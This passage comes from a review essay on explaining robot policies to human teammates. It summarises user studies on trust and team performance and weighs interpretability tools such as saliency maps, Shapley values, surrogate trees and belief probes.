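| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |
| Live forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Live actions | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Live actions and forces | 82.6 | 64.4% |

Showing people the robot's sequence of actions live accounted for most of the increase in trust, and adding the forces changed very little. The robot performed best when it used both kinds of information, so the display people need may leave out information the robot relies on.

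UCLA Samueli's *In Robots We Trust?* (2019) reported that the people who predicted the robot accurately also trusted it most. The exception was the text group, which predicted the robot about 11 percentage points more accurately than the group with no explanation but trusted it slightly less.

The low trust may have had more to do with when the summary appeared than with its being text. Two of the researchers explained in Smithsonian magazine's *A New Study Finds People Prefer Robots That Explain Themselves* that the summary came after the robot had finished its attempt, while the other displays ran during it. A separate study, LeMasurier (2024), also suggests that timing matters. It found that people trusted a robot more, and found its explanations easier to understand, when it predicted problems than when it explained failures afterwards.

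Edmonds and colleagues didn't test whether people trusted the robot more when it was about to succeed than when it was about to fail. Trust questionnaires can also miss changes in trust. In *Impact of explanation on trust of a novel mobile robot*, Rosenthal and Carter (2020) had people supervise a robot while doing a second task, and inferred trust from the participants' behavior. Explanations changed that behavior at first, but the effect faded over repeated trials. The participants' survey answers didn't reflect these changes.

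Ratings may also reflect how well participants have just done. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), people answered questions with the help of a virtual agent, and explainability correlated with both trust and performance. But they had seen a running total of their score before they filled in the trust survey, so some may have rated the agent highly because they had done well, whatever they thought of its explanations.

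### Whether the team does better

In their second Minecraft experiment, Paleja and colleagues had 30 people, each with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience, build the house with the robot as quickly as possible. Each person built the house once without an explanation, once with status messages and once with decision trees, in random order. The researchers told participants they were working with three different robots, but all three ran the same program.

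Participants had built the house alone beforehand, and the researchers clustered them by their times into novices (13 people) and experts (17). Novices finished significantly faster with status messages than with either the trees or no explanation. The trees gave them no advantage over having no explanation. Experts were significantly slower with explanations than without.

Half of the participants saw only how the robot chose its own action, and the other half also saw how it guessed what they were doing. Experts who saw both were slower than experts who saw only the choice of action. Paleja and colleagues think reading took the experts more time than it saved. The researchers had programmed the robot to be cooperative, so an experienced player may already have known roughly what it would do.

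Participants' opinions didn't match these times. Both novices and experts rated the robot with trees as more intelligent and as a better teammate than the robot without an explanation. The groups are small, and the researchers divided participants into novices and experts after seeing the data, so the difference between the two skill levels needs another test.

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) reports a similar but weaker pattern among skilled players. The experiment used Overcooked, a game in which two players prepare soups in a shared kitchen. The agent had learned a two-level policy. A manager, much like a controller that chooses macro-actions, picks one of twelve subtasks, such as putting an onion in a pot, and workers carry it out. The explanation consists only of the manager's choice.

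Early trials showed that announcing every choice overwhelmed people, because the manager makes a new choice at every time step. The final system made announcements only at certain moments, such as when the person blocked the agent's way or the agent switched subtasks, and waited at least six seconds before making another. Of the 38 people in the analysis, 14 read the announcements, 10 heard them and 14 received none. Each person played four 80-second rounds.

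People without explanations averaged 125 points, and people with them averaged 114. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with groups of this size, a true difference that large would reach significance only about three times in ten. People who heard the announcements improved by 11.2 points per round, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those with none, but these differences could also be due to chance.

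The participants' comments suggest two practical problems. Several people in the text group didn't notice the messages until later rounds. Those who heard the messages were somewhat less inclined to trust the agent, though again the difference was not significant. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that this was because the manager sometimes switched subtasks before finishing one, so the agent announced one thing and did another. A tool robot that says "fetching sandpaper" would have the same problem if it chose its subtask again at every step.

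### Letting people edit the policy

If an explanation shows a person that the robot has a bad habit, the person still needs some way to change it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, tested this with 50 people, also in Overcooked. They trained a decision tree directly by reinforcement learning and then removed the branches that could never apply. The finished trees had only two or three leaves. Each participant played four rounds in each of two kitchens, and the five groups of ten differed in what happened between rounds:

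- People in the editing group could change the tree's questions and actions, with no time limit.
- In another group, the agent retrained itself for five minutes on a model of the person's play and then showed its new tree.
- A third group could look at the tree, which never changed.
- A fourth group played with the same unchanging tree but never saw it.
- The last group played with a neural network, which they couldn't see either.

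In one kitchen, a barrier forced the players to pass each other ingredients. In the other, they could work alone, but soups with mixed ingredients earned more, and sharing made those easier to cook.

People who could see the decision tree did not do measurably better than people who played with the same tree hidden from them. In the kitchen where cooperation was optional, people who could edit the tree scored higher than people who could only look at it, and they improved significantly from round to round. People who already knew decision trees improved more. In the kitchen with the barrier, no group improved significantly over the four rounds.

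The neural network did better than all four tree groups in the kitchen with the barrier, although several people in the editing group beat its best scores in later rounds. In the other kitchen, its lead over the editing group wasn't statistically significant. The network was already the better player, so this isn't a fair test of whether readability helps a team. With simulated partners, it had averaged 403 points in one kitchen and 295 in the other, while the trees had averaged 315 and 171. Readability may have contributed to that gap, since the researchers found readable policies harder to train.

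None of the teams cooperated very well. For the kitchen with optional cooperation, Paleja and colleagues also wrote two simple programs by hand. With one, a pair of agents worked separately and earned 306 points, while with the other, a pair passed ingredients across the counter and earned 408, a third more. No group of people working with a trained teammate came close to 408.

Some of the gap may arise because a person has to work out a plan with an unfamiliar partner, while two copies of a program share one from the start. But the neural network also fell short with the simulated partners it had trained with. The researchers point out that about a third of those partners acted at random, which would teach an agent to rely on itself. In another kitchen, they tried to cooperate with an existing trained agent by handing it ingredients over a counter. The agent froze for most of the game, and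 the team scored 0. When the person gave up and worked separately, the team scored 40. A person given an accurate explanation of such an agent would learn to stop trying to cooperate, which would be useful but wouldn't help the two work together.

Not everyone could use the editor. People rated its usability 58 on average, with some ratings above 75 and others below 35. An interface for a workshop would have to suit workers who have never seen a decision tree.

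### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What people were doing | What they could change | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft (48 people) | Watching | Nothing | Trees improved predictions |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay (231) | Watching clips | Nothing | Trees worked better than text |
| Edmonds and colleagues (150) | Watching videos | Nothing | Live actions gave the best predictions and the most trust |
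| Boggess and colleagues, two experiments (20 and 21) | Answering questions | Nothing | More correct answers |
| Siu and colleagues (62) | Checking specifications | Nothing | 45% correct, with no benefit from text or trees |
| Hurley and colleagues | Checking specifications | Nothing | 65% correct, with no benefit from active learning |
| Paleja and colleagues, Minecraft (30) | Building against the clock | Their own work | Messages helped novices; explanations slowed experts |
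| Fernandes and Sardinha (38) | Cooking in 80-second rounds | Their own work | No significant effect |
| Paleja and colleagues, Overcooked (50) | Studying the tree between rounds | Their own work and, in one group, the tree | Editing helped in one kitchen; looking alone did not |

Time pressure explains part of the pattern. The best evidence is the two Minecraft experiments, where the same kind of tree helped people who were only watching but didn't speed up people who were building a house. But time pressure can't be the whole explanation, because people in the Overcooked study could look at a tiny tree between rounds, when they had nothing else to do, and still gained nothing from it.

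Being able to act on the information seems at least as important. People in the editing and viewing groups started with the same tree, and only those who could change it did better. Learning that the robot will fetch stone next gives a person some understanding, but it saves time only if the person then acts differently. Fernandes and Sardinha's announcements may have failed for this reason as well. In a kitchen where both players can see each other, "I want to put onion in pot" seldom gives a skilled player reason to act differently.

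An explanation is less valuable to people who are skilled at the task, because they can already guess what a sensible teammate will do. It is more valuable to people who are familiar with the notation, such as those who knew decision trees or had experience of computer science. A veteran carpenter who has never seen a decision tree would probably be better served by a short message at the moment it matters.

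These experiments can't show whether having a physical robot present makes a difference. Edmonds and colleagues used one, but people saw it only on video, and the other studies in the table used simulations or written descriptions. A person standing next to a robot arm has more reason to want a correct prediction and less attention to spare for a screen, and no participant in these experiments faced that combination.

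### The missing uncertainty

None of the ten experiments in the table showed people the robot's model uncertainty. A few displays included information that could be mistaken for it. The leaves of the Overcooked trees gave a probability for each action, but these probabilities described how the agent randomized its choices. Boggess and colleagues' summaries listed how often each plan had occurred in 100 trial runs, and the word "may" in their answers meant that the order of two tasks was unclear from the robots' records. More runs would make the frequencies more precise but would not make the robots' behavior less variable.

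The Minecraft robot came closest to showing a belief about its partner, because one of its trees inferred what the person was doing. But it displayed a single answer with no probability, so people couldn't tell an uncertain answer from a reliable one. Experiments on stated confidence, such as Wang and colleagues' scouting game, provided a confidence figure but no readable policy.

An experiment with the tool robot could combine a readable policy with an uncertainty estimate. In two different jobs, the robot would give each tool a one-third chance of coming next. In the first job, it would do so because it had never met the worker, and in the second because the worker picks tools at random. Both groups of participants would see the policy, and one group would also see how much the robot's models disagreed. If seeing the disagreement helped, that group would tell the robot the tool order in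 the first job and not try to correct it in the second.

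## What general interpretability tools show and leave out

An engineer could run that experiment on the tool robot because its planner keeps many separate models of the worker and can compare them. A robot that runs on a single neural network has no such set of models to compare, so the engineer would probably turn to general interpretability tools, which work on many kinds of network and don't depend on the task.

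Suppose a worker at the bench is waiting for the tape measure while the robot is in the storeroom picking up the sandpaper. To help a teammate in this situation, an interpretability tool should represent the robot's memory, because the robot can act differently in the same scene depending on what it remembers. It should also recover the robot's belief and give a calibrated estimate of the robot's uncertainty. The teammate has to be able to use the tool while working.

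### Saliency maps

A saliency map takes one input to a network, usually an image, and colors each part by how strongly it affects the output. The simplest method covers a small patch of the image and measures the change:

S(patch) = q(I) − q(I′)

Here I is the original image, I′ is the image with the patch covered, and q is the network's estimate of the return from the action it chose. Repeating this for every patch gives the map.

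In the storeroom, the map might highlight the sandpaper on its shelf and the free space in the basket. The worker learns little from this, because the robot chose the sandpaper in response to something that happened at the bench several minutes ago and isn't in the image. An engineer could extend the method to earlier inputs, since they affect the output of a network with memory. The map might then highlight the moment when the worker left the clamp in the basket. This would show that the moment affected the robot's choice, but not what the robot inferred from it.

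Researchers have often read saliency maps as explanations without testing them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about game-playing agents that relied on these maps. Forty of the claims offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues then tested three such explanations in versions of Atari games whose state they could change directly. In Breakout, a popular claim is that agents learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel is bright on the saliency map. If the agent recognized tunnels, the tunnel should have stayed bright when the researchers moved the bricks sideways, but its brightness depended heavily on its position. In Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, the displayed score was bright. Different changes to the score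 harmed the agent's play by different amounts, but the brightness followed much the same pattern as before. Enemies also seemed to become bright when they came close to the player, but the researchers found almost no relationship between brightness and distance when they measured it. Atrey and colleagues conclude that saliency maps are useful for suggesting hypotheses, which researchers then have to test.

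One reply is to test the maps themselves. In *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, Huber, Limmer and André (2021) compared five methods on four games. They first replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change when the weights do, and for most methods it did. One method hardly responded to changes in the output layer, but it improved when the researchers limited it to measuring the chosen action.

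The second test started with a fully obscured image and uncovered pixels in the order of importance given by the map. If the map is right, the network's preference for its original action should return quickly. No method did well on every version of this test. In the version that obscured the image with random noise, maps with randomly assigned importance did better than all five methods in two of the four games. Most of the maps therefore depend on the network, but they don't reliably identify the pixels that most affect its choice.

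Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the tasks used may partly explain why saliency methods for image classifiers failed the random-weights test. This weakens one argument against the maps but doesn't show that they are accurate.

The most constructive reply adds the experiments that Atrey and colleagues found missing. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) add up the saliency of the pixels in each object, such as the ball or the paddle. They follow these totals through training, compare agents trained under different conditions and check the differences against behavior. This revealed strategies that the reward had encouraged by accident and agents that relied too heavily on redundant sensors. The method needs a list of objects and a set of images in which all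 of them are visible and none overlap. It is more useful to an engineer comparing versions of a robot than to a worker who wants to know about one trip.

Retzlaff and colleagues list saliency maps among the explanations for people who work with a deployed system. A worker could glance at a map but would have to interpret it while doing something else, and it gives no probability. A bright patch means that covering that part of the image would change the output a lot, which can be true whether the robot is 51% or 99% sure.

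### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. In reinforcement learning, they divide credit for a result among the features of the robot's input, such as its position and the number of tools in its basket. If there are n features, the credit for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n!] × [v(C and i) − v(C)]

The sum runs over every set C of the other features, |C| is the number of features in C, and v(C) is the result when only those features are known. The formula gives the average change in the result when feature i becomes known, over all possible orders of revealing the features one at a time.

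Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, distinguish between explaining an agent's action, the return it leads to, and a prediction of that return. In their example, a self-driving car reaches two junctions, each with a sign that gives a direction and a distance. The second sign reads "left, 2 miles". The car can work out the correct turn from either the direction or the distance, and it earns 9 points on average if it has at least one of them and 4 if it has neither. Whichever it gets first adds 5 points and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders credits each with 2.5.

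At the first junction, both turns lead to the goal by routes of equal length, so the sign gets no credit for the return, even though its direction makes the car turn right. Explaining the turn therefore requires the credit for the action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2023), an earlier paper by the same researchers, shows that applying Shapley values to a network's estimate of the return explains neither the agent's behavior nor its performance.

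These definitions assume that the agent can see the full state, so dividing credit among the visible features couldn't explain why the tool robot collected fewer tools in each of its first three episodes. An engineer could count past observations as features, but an exact calculation needs every possible set of features, and the number of sets grows from 1,024 for ten features to more than a billion for thirty. In *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, Beechey and Şimşek (2025) instead train a network to estimate the Shapley values and update it as the policy changes. That would help with a robot that keeps learning, but it adds a second network whose errors the worker can't see.

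Applying Shapley values to the belief itself doesn't work well either. In the tiger problem, each door's probability determines the other's, so each gets exactly half the credit, whatever the agent believes. Shapley values also measure only an input's influence, so they don't show a worker what probability the robot assigns to the tape measure.

### Surrogate decision trees

A surrogate tree is a decision tree that imitates a trained network. The best-known method for building one is VIPER, from Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*:

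1. The network acts for a while, and the program records each state and the network's action.
2. The program fits a tree to these records.
3. The tree acts, and the program records what the network would have done in every state the tree reaches.
4. The program adds these records to the old ones and fits a new tree. After repeating this several times, it keeps the tree that performs best.

The third step is necessary because a tree that makes a small mistake can end up in states the network would never have reached. VIPER also gives more weight to states in which a mistake would be expensive:

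w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the network's estimate of the return from state s, and the second term is the return after the worst possible action. If the worst action would reduce the return by 100 points in one state and by 2 in another, a record of the first state is 50 times as likely to be drawn for training the tree.

VIPER's trees played Pong perfectly with fewer than 1,000 nodes, using the positions and speeds of the objects instead of pixels. Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. Checking a tree for a simplified version of Pong, they found a case where it would lose. After they made the paddle slightly longer, they could prove that the tree would never lose. People can't go through hundreds of branches the way a program can, and *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) criticizes VIPER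 for growing trees too deep for people to follow.

Surrogate trees also lose performance on harder tasks. In *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) made about 40,000 simple imitations of trained networks, including trees and linear formulas. The imitations almost always matched the networks on simple control problems, but on average they did worse on simulated robots and Atari games. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026), trees with up to 1,024 leaves scored much lower than the original networks at making two simulated robots run or walk, though one tree did better than its network at landing a spacecraft.

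For a human teammate, a tree's fidelity to the robot's policy matters more than its reward. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, fitted a decision tree with 100 leaves to a network that manages a power grid. The tree's first choice matched the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. If a robot's tree did equally well and its errors were independent, a worker relying on it would correctly predict three decisions in a row only about 48% of the time. The network's preferred action was among the tree's top three choices in 99.9% of test states, so the tree is much better at ruling actions out than at identifying the one the network prefers.

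VIPER's trees have no memory and select each action from the current state alone, so a tree whose input described only the storeroom would have to select the same action on every trip. If the robot has an explicit belief, an engineer could add that belief to the tree's inputs, and the result would be close to the belief rules of Mazzi and colleagues.

The percentages at the leaves can also be mistaken for the robot's confidence. If 60% of the recorded states at a leaf led to "fetch sandpaper," the robot might still have been certain of its choice in every one of those states, because the percentage measures how well the tree's questions separate the network's choices.

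*Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) uses a surrogate tree as the first step in producing plain-language explanations. A worker at a bench can use a sentence more easily than a tree, but when the tree chooses a different action from the network, the worker gets a fluent explanation of something the robot wouldn't do.

### Selected demonstrations

Another way to explain a policy is with a policy summary, a small set of examples of the robot's behavior chosen to help people predict what it will do in other situations. *Interactively Explaining Robot Policies to Humans* points out that most research on these summaries used simulated robots. It added physical interaction with a real robot and reports that combining virtual and physical training has advantages. In a related method, Personalized Policy Summarization, people first answer questions that reveal what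 they expect the robot to do, and the examples are then chosen to correct their mistakes.

VIPER's weight would be one reasonable way to find examples, because it picks out the situations where the robot's choice makes the most difference. The examples also need to differ from each other. When Huber and colleagues adjusted their saliency methods, they needed ten game states to represent 1,000, and tried an algorithm designed for policy summaries. It worked well only when they required the states to be very different. With a looser requirement, its selections were worse than random ones.

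Demonstrations can show how the robot's memory affects its choices if they start early enough. In a clip that begins in the storeroom, the robot picks up the sandpaper for no apparent reason. Two longer clips could show it choosing different tools in the same storeroom after different events at the bench. The viewer would still have to guess what the robot believed in each clip and how sure it was. A worker who trained with the clips the day before may understand the robot's habits very well and still not know which tool it is about to bring.

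### Reading a belief from the network's activations

The tools so far explain a network through its inputs and outputs. A probe works on its activations, the numbers that the network computes on the way from one to the other, including any memory it carries forward. It is a small model that engineers train to predict a known quantity from those numbers. A linear probe for a belief b has the form

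b ≈ Wa + c

where a is the list of activations and training sets the numbers in W and c.

We have good theoretical reason to expect a network's activations to encode a belief. A belief retains all the information from the history that is needed to choose good actions, so a network that chooses well must have computed something that serves the same purpose, at least for the decisions it faces.

In *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022) measured how many bits of information a network's memory contains about the exact belief, a quantity called mutual information, for five types of recurrent network. In one task, an agent sees a sign at the start of a corridor and has to remember it until a junction at the other end, where it turns toward a treasure. A corridor of length 50 has 102 possible states before the end,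 so the mutual information can be at most log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum return.

In that version of the task, the correct belief is always certain, so the result shows that the networks tracked the state but not that they represented uncertainty. The other tasks provide better evidence that they did. In one, the agent sometimes moved in a random direction, and in two others it crossed a mountain with only a noisy reading of its altitude. The networks' information about the belief again rose during training, and networks with more of it tended to get more reward, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.60.

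Lambrechts and colleagues also added hidden quantities that had no effect on the reward, and the networks' information about these fell during training. A robot trained only to bring the right tool might therefore keep no estimate of when the worker will finish, even if the worker would find one useful. In that case, no probe could recover the estimate.

Mutual information counts any relationship, however complicated, so a high score doesn't show that a belief is easy to read. A scrambled copy of the belief would score as highly as a clear one. Lambrechts and colleagues needed another neural network to estimate the mutual information.

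Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) show in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that a linear probe can be enough to recover beliefs from a network's activations. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol in sequences from a random process with three hidden states. Because they had designed the process, they could calculate the exact belief about the hidden state after every sequence. A linear probe recovered these beliefs from 64 activations, including the intricate pattern they form when plotted in a triangle. The probe still worked when fitted to 20% of the data and tested on the rest, but it failed when the researchers shuffled the beliefs among the sequences.

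A second process had 36 possible beliefs, some of which lead to the same prediction for the next symbol. The network still represented these beliefs separately, but not in its final layer. The probe recovered them only from all the layers together. An engineer who checked only the final layer of a robot's network could wrongly conclude that the network represented no belief.

These two experiments are the strongest evidence that readable beliefs could come from ordinary networks, but neither closely resembles a robot working beside a person. Shai and colleagues used a network that only predicts symbols, without taking actions or earning reward, so it has to track whatever affects the next symbols. The agents in Lambrechts and colleagues' experiment kept mainly what affected their return.

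### What a probe still needs

To train a probe for beliefs, engineers need examples of the correct belief. They could simulate workers with known habits, calculate the exact belief at each moment, and train the probe to predict that belief from the robot's activations. The probe would be reliable only if real workers resembled the simulated ones. They could also use records of real jobs and train the probe to predict which tool the worker took next. They could check whether those predictions are calibrated, but even a calibrated probe might be using information in the activations that the policy ignores, so it wouldn't show what the robot bases its decisions on.

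A probe also detects only what the engineers have named, so it can't detect a habit that isn't on their list. A linear probe's outputs aren't limited to the range from 0 to 1, so even a usually accurate probe may occasionally produce a "probability" of −3%.

The most important gap is that neither experiment showed that the belief drives the action. Both found only a correspondence between activations and beliefs, and a network can contain information that it doesn't use. Engineers could test this by changing the activations so that the probe reads "tape measure" instead of "sandpaper" and leaving everything else alone. If the robot then picks up the tape measure, the belief probably affects its choice. If it still picks up the sandpaper, the probe may have found unused information. This is the same kind of test as moving the bricks in Breakout.

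Another approach is to build the belief into the network. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the unlabeled memory of a recurrent network with two parts, μ for the agent's belief and Σ for its uncertainty. The policy reads these instead of the raw memory, so engineers know where to find the information that drives its actions. But training still determines what the numbers in μ represent, and Σ isn't necessarily calibrated.

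If engineers don't know what to look for, they can use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild each list of activations from a few items in a large dictionary:

a ≈ c + Σ fᵢdᵢ

Each dᵢ is a fixed pattern of activations, called a feature, and fᵢ is its current strength. Training penalizes the use of many features at once, so most strengths are zero. The features come without names, so engineers usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most strongly and guess what those inputs have in common.

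To work out what a feature represents in a robot that acts on beliefs, engineers would have to look at what happened before each camera image, not just at the image itself. A feature for "the worker has already refused the clamp" could be active in a hundred images of the storeroom that have nothing visible in common. Even a correctly named feature has a strength rather than a probability, so a strength of 4 doesn't necessarily mean the robot is twice as sure as at 2.

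| Tool | Does it represent memory? | Does it recover the belief? | Is its uncertainty calibrated? | Can a teammate use it during the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency map | Only if it covers past inputs | No | It gives none | Yes, but it takes interpretation |
| Shapley values | Only if past observations count as features | No | They give none | Possibly, with a fast approximation |
| Surrogate tree | No | No, though it can use a belief the robot supplies | It gives none | Only if it is small |
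| Selected demonstrations | Yes, if they include the earlier events | No | They give none | No, they are training |
| Probe | Yes | Yes, in small artificial tasks | Only after a separate check | Yes in principle, as a short message |
| Sparse autoencoder | Yes | Possibly, as unnamed features | No | Only after engineers name the features |

A probe is the most promising of these tools for the waiting worker. Once it is trained, computing three probabilities from 64 activations takes 192 multiplications, so a display could update at every step.

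### Networks that control robots directly

Vision-language-action models are large networks that take camera images and an instruction in words and produce a robot's movements. Many contain a transformer, so engineers can attach probes and sparse autoencoders to them much as they do to language models. Whether these tools find a belief depends first on what the model receives. If it receives only the current image and the instruction, a probe might recover what the image suggests about the worker, but nothing from the last trip to the bench, because the model has no memory of it.

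Many of these models learn by imitating recorded demonstrations, often with a person controlling the robot. Imitation requires a model to track whatever the demonstrators' movements depended on. If the demonstrators knew the tool order in advance, the model would not learn from the recordings to be unsure about it.

The readable policies from earlier sections are no easier to apply here. Controllers need a manageable set of observations, and computing their exact value requires a finite model. Decision trees need named features, and belief rules need a recorded belief and often an expert's template. A vision-language-action model supplies pixels and motor commands instead. Glanois and colleagues note that even a simple model isn't understandable part by part if its inputs aren't understandable. For example, a tree that splits on whether pixel 20,417 is brighter than 0.3 doesn't help anyone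 understand the policy.

Macro-actions can solve part of this problem. A small policy can choose among named skills, such as fetching a tool, while the large network only carries them out. Engineers can then draw the small policy as a controller or a tree. The drawing shows how the policy chooses a skill, but not how the network carries it out.

Probes could supply the missing names. An engineer could train one to estimate the probability of each tool, then fit a belief rule to its output, such as "fetches only the sandpaper when the probe's estimate is at least 0.93." The worker would get a short rule and a current probability from a network that provides neither. But both the probe and the rule would be approximations, and the rule could fit the robot's past decisions well even if the probe relied on information the robot doesn't use.

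### Whether a general approach now exists

Taken literally, Amato and Marsella's claim that no general approach existed for human-robot interaction was already too strong in 2021. VIPER dates from 2018, and an engineer can use it, or a saliency map, on a robot that works with people.

But their plan also called for showing teammates the beliefs and uncertainty of a robot that keeps learning, and in that sense the claim still seems right in 2026. The general tools either leave out the robot's beliefs or haven't been shown to recover them outside small artificial tasks, and the methods that do show beliefs need a robot designed to supply them. A convincing counterexample would be a robot whose network wasn't built to be readable, but whose display stays calibrated as the worker's habits change and helps the worker make better decisions.
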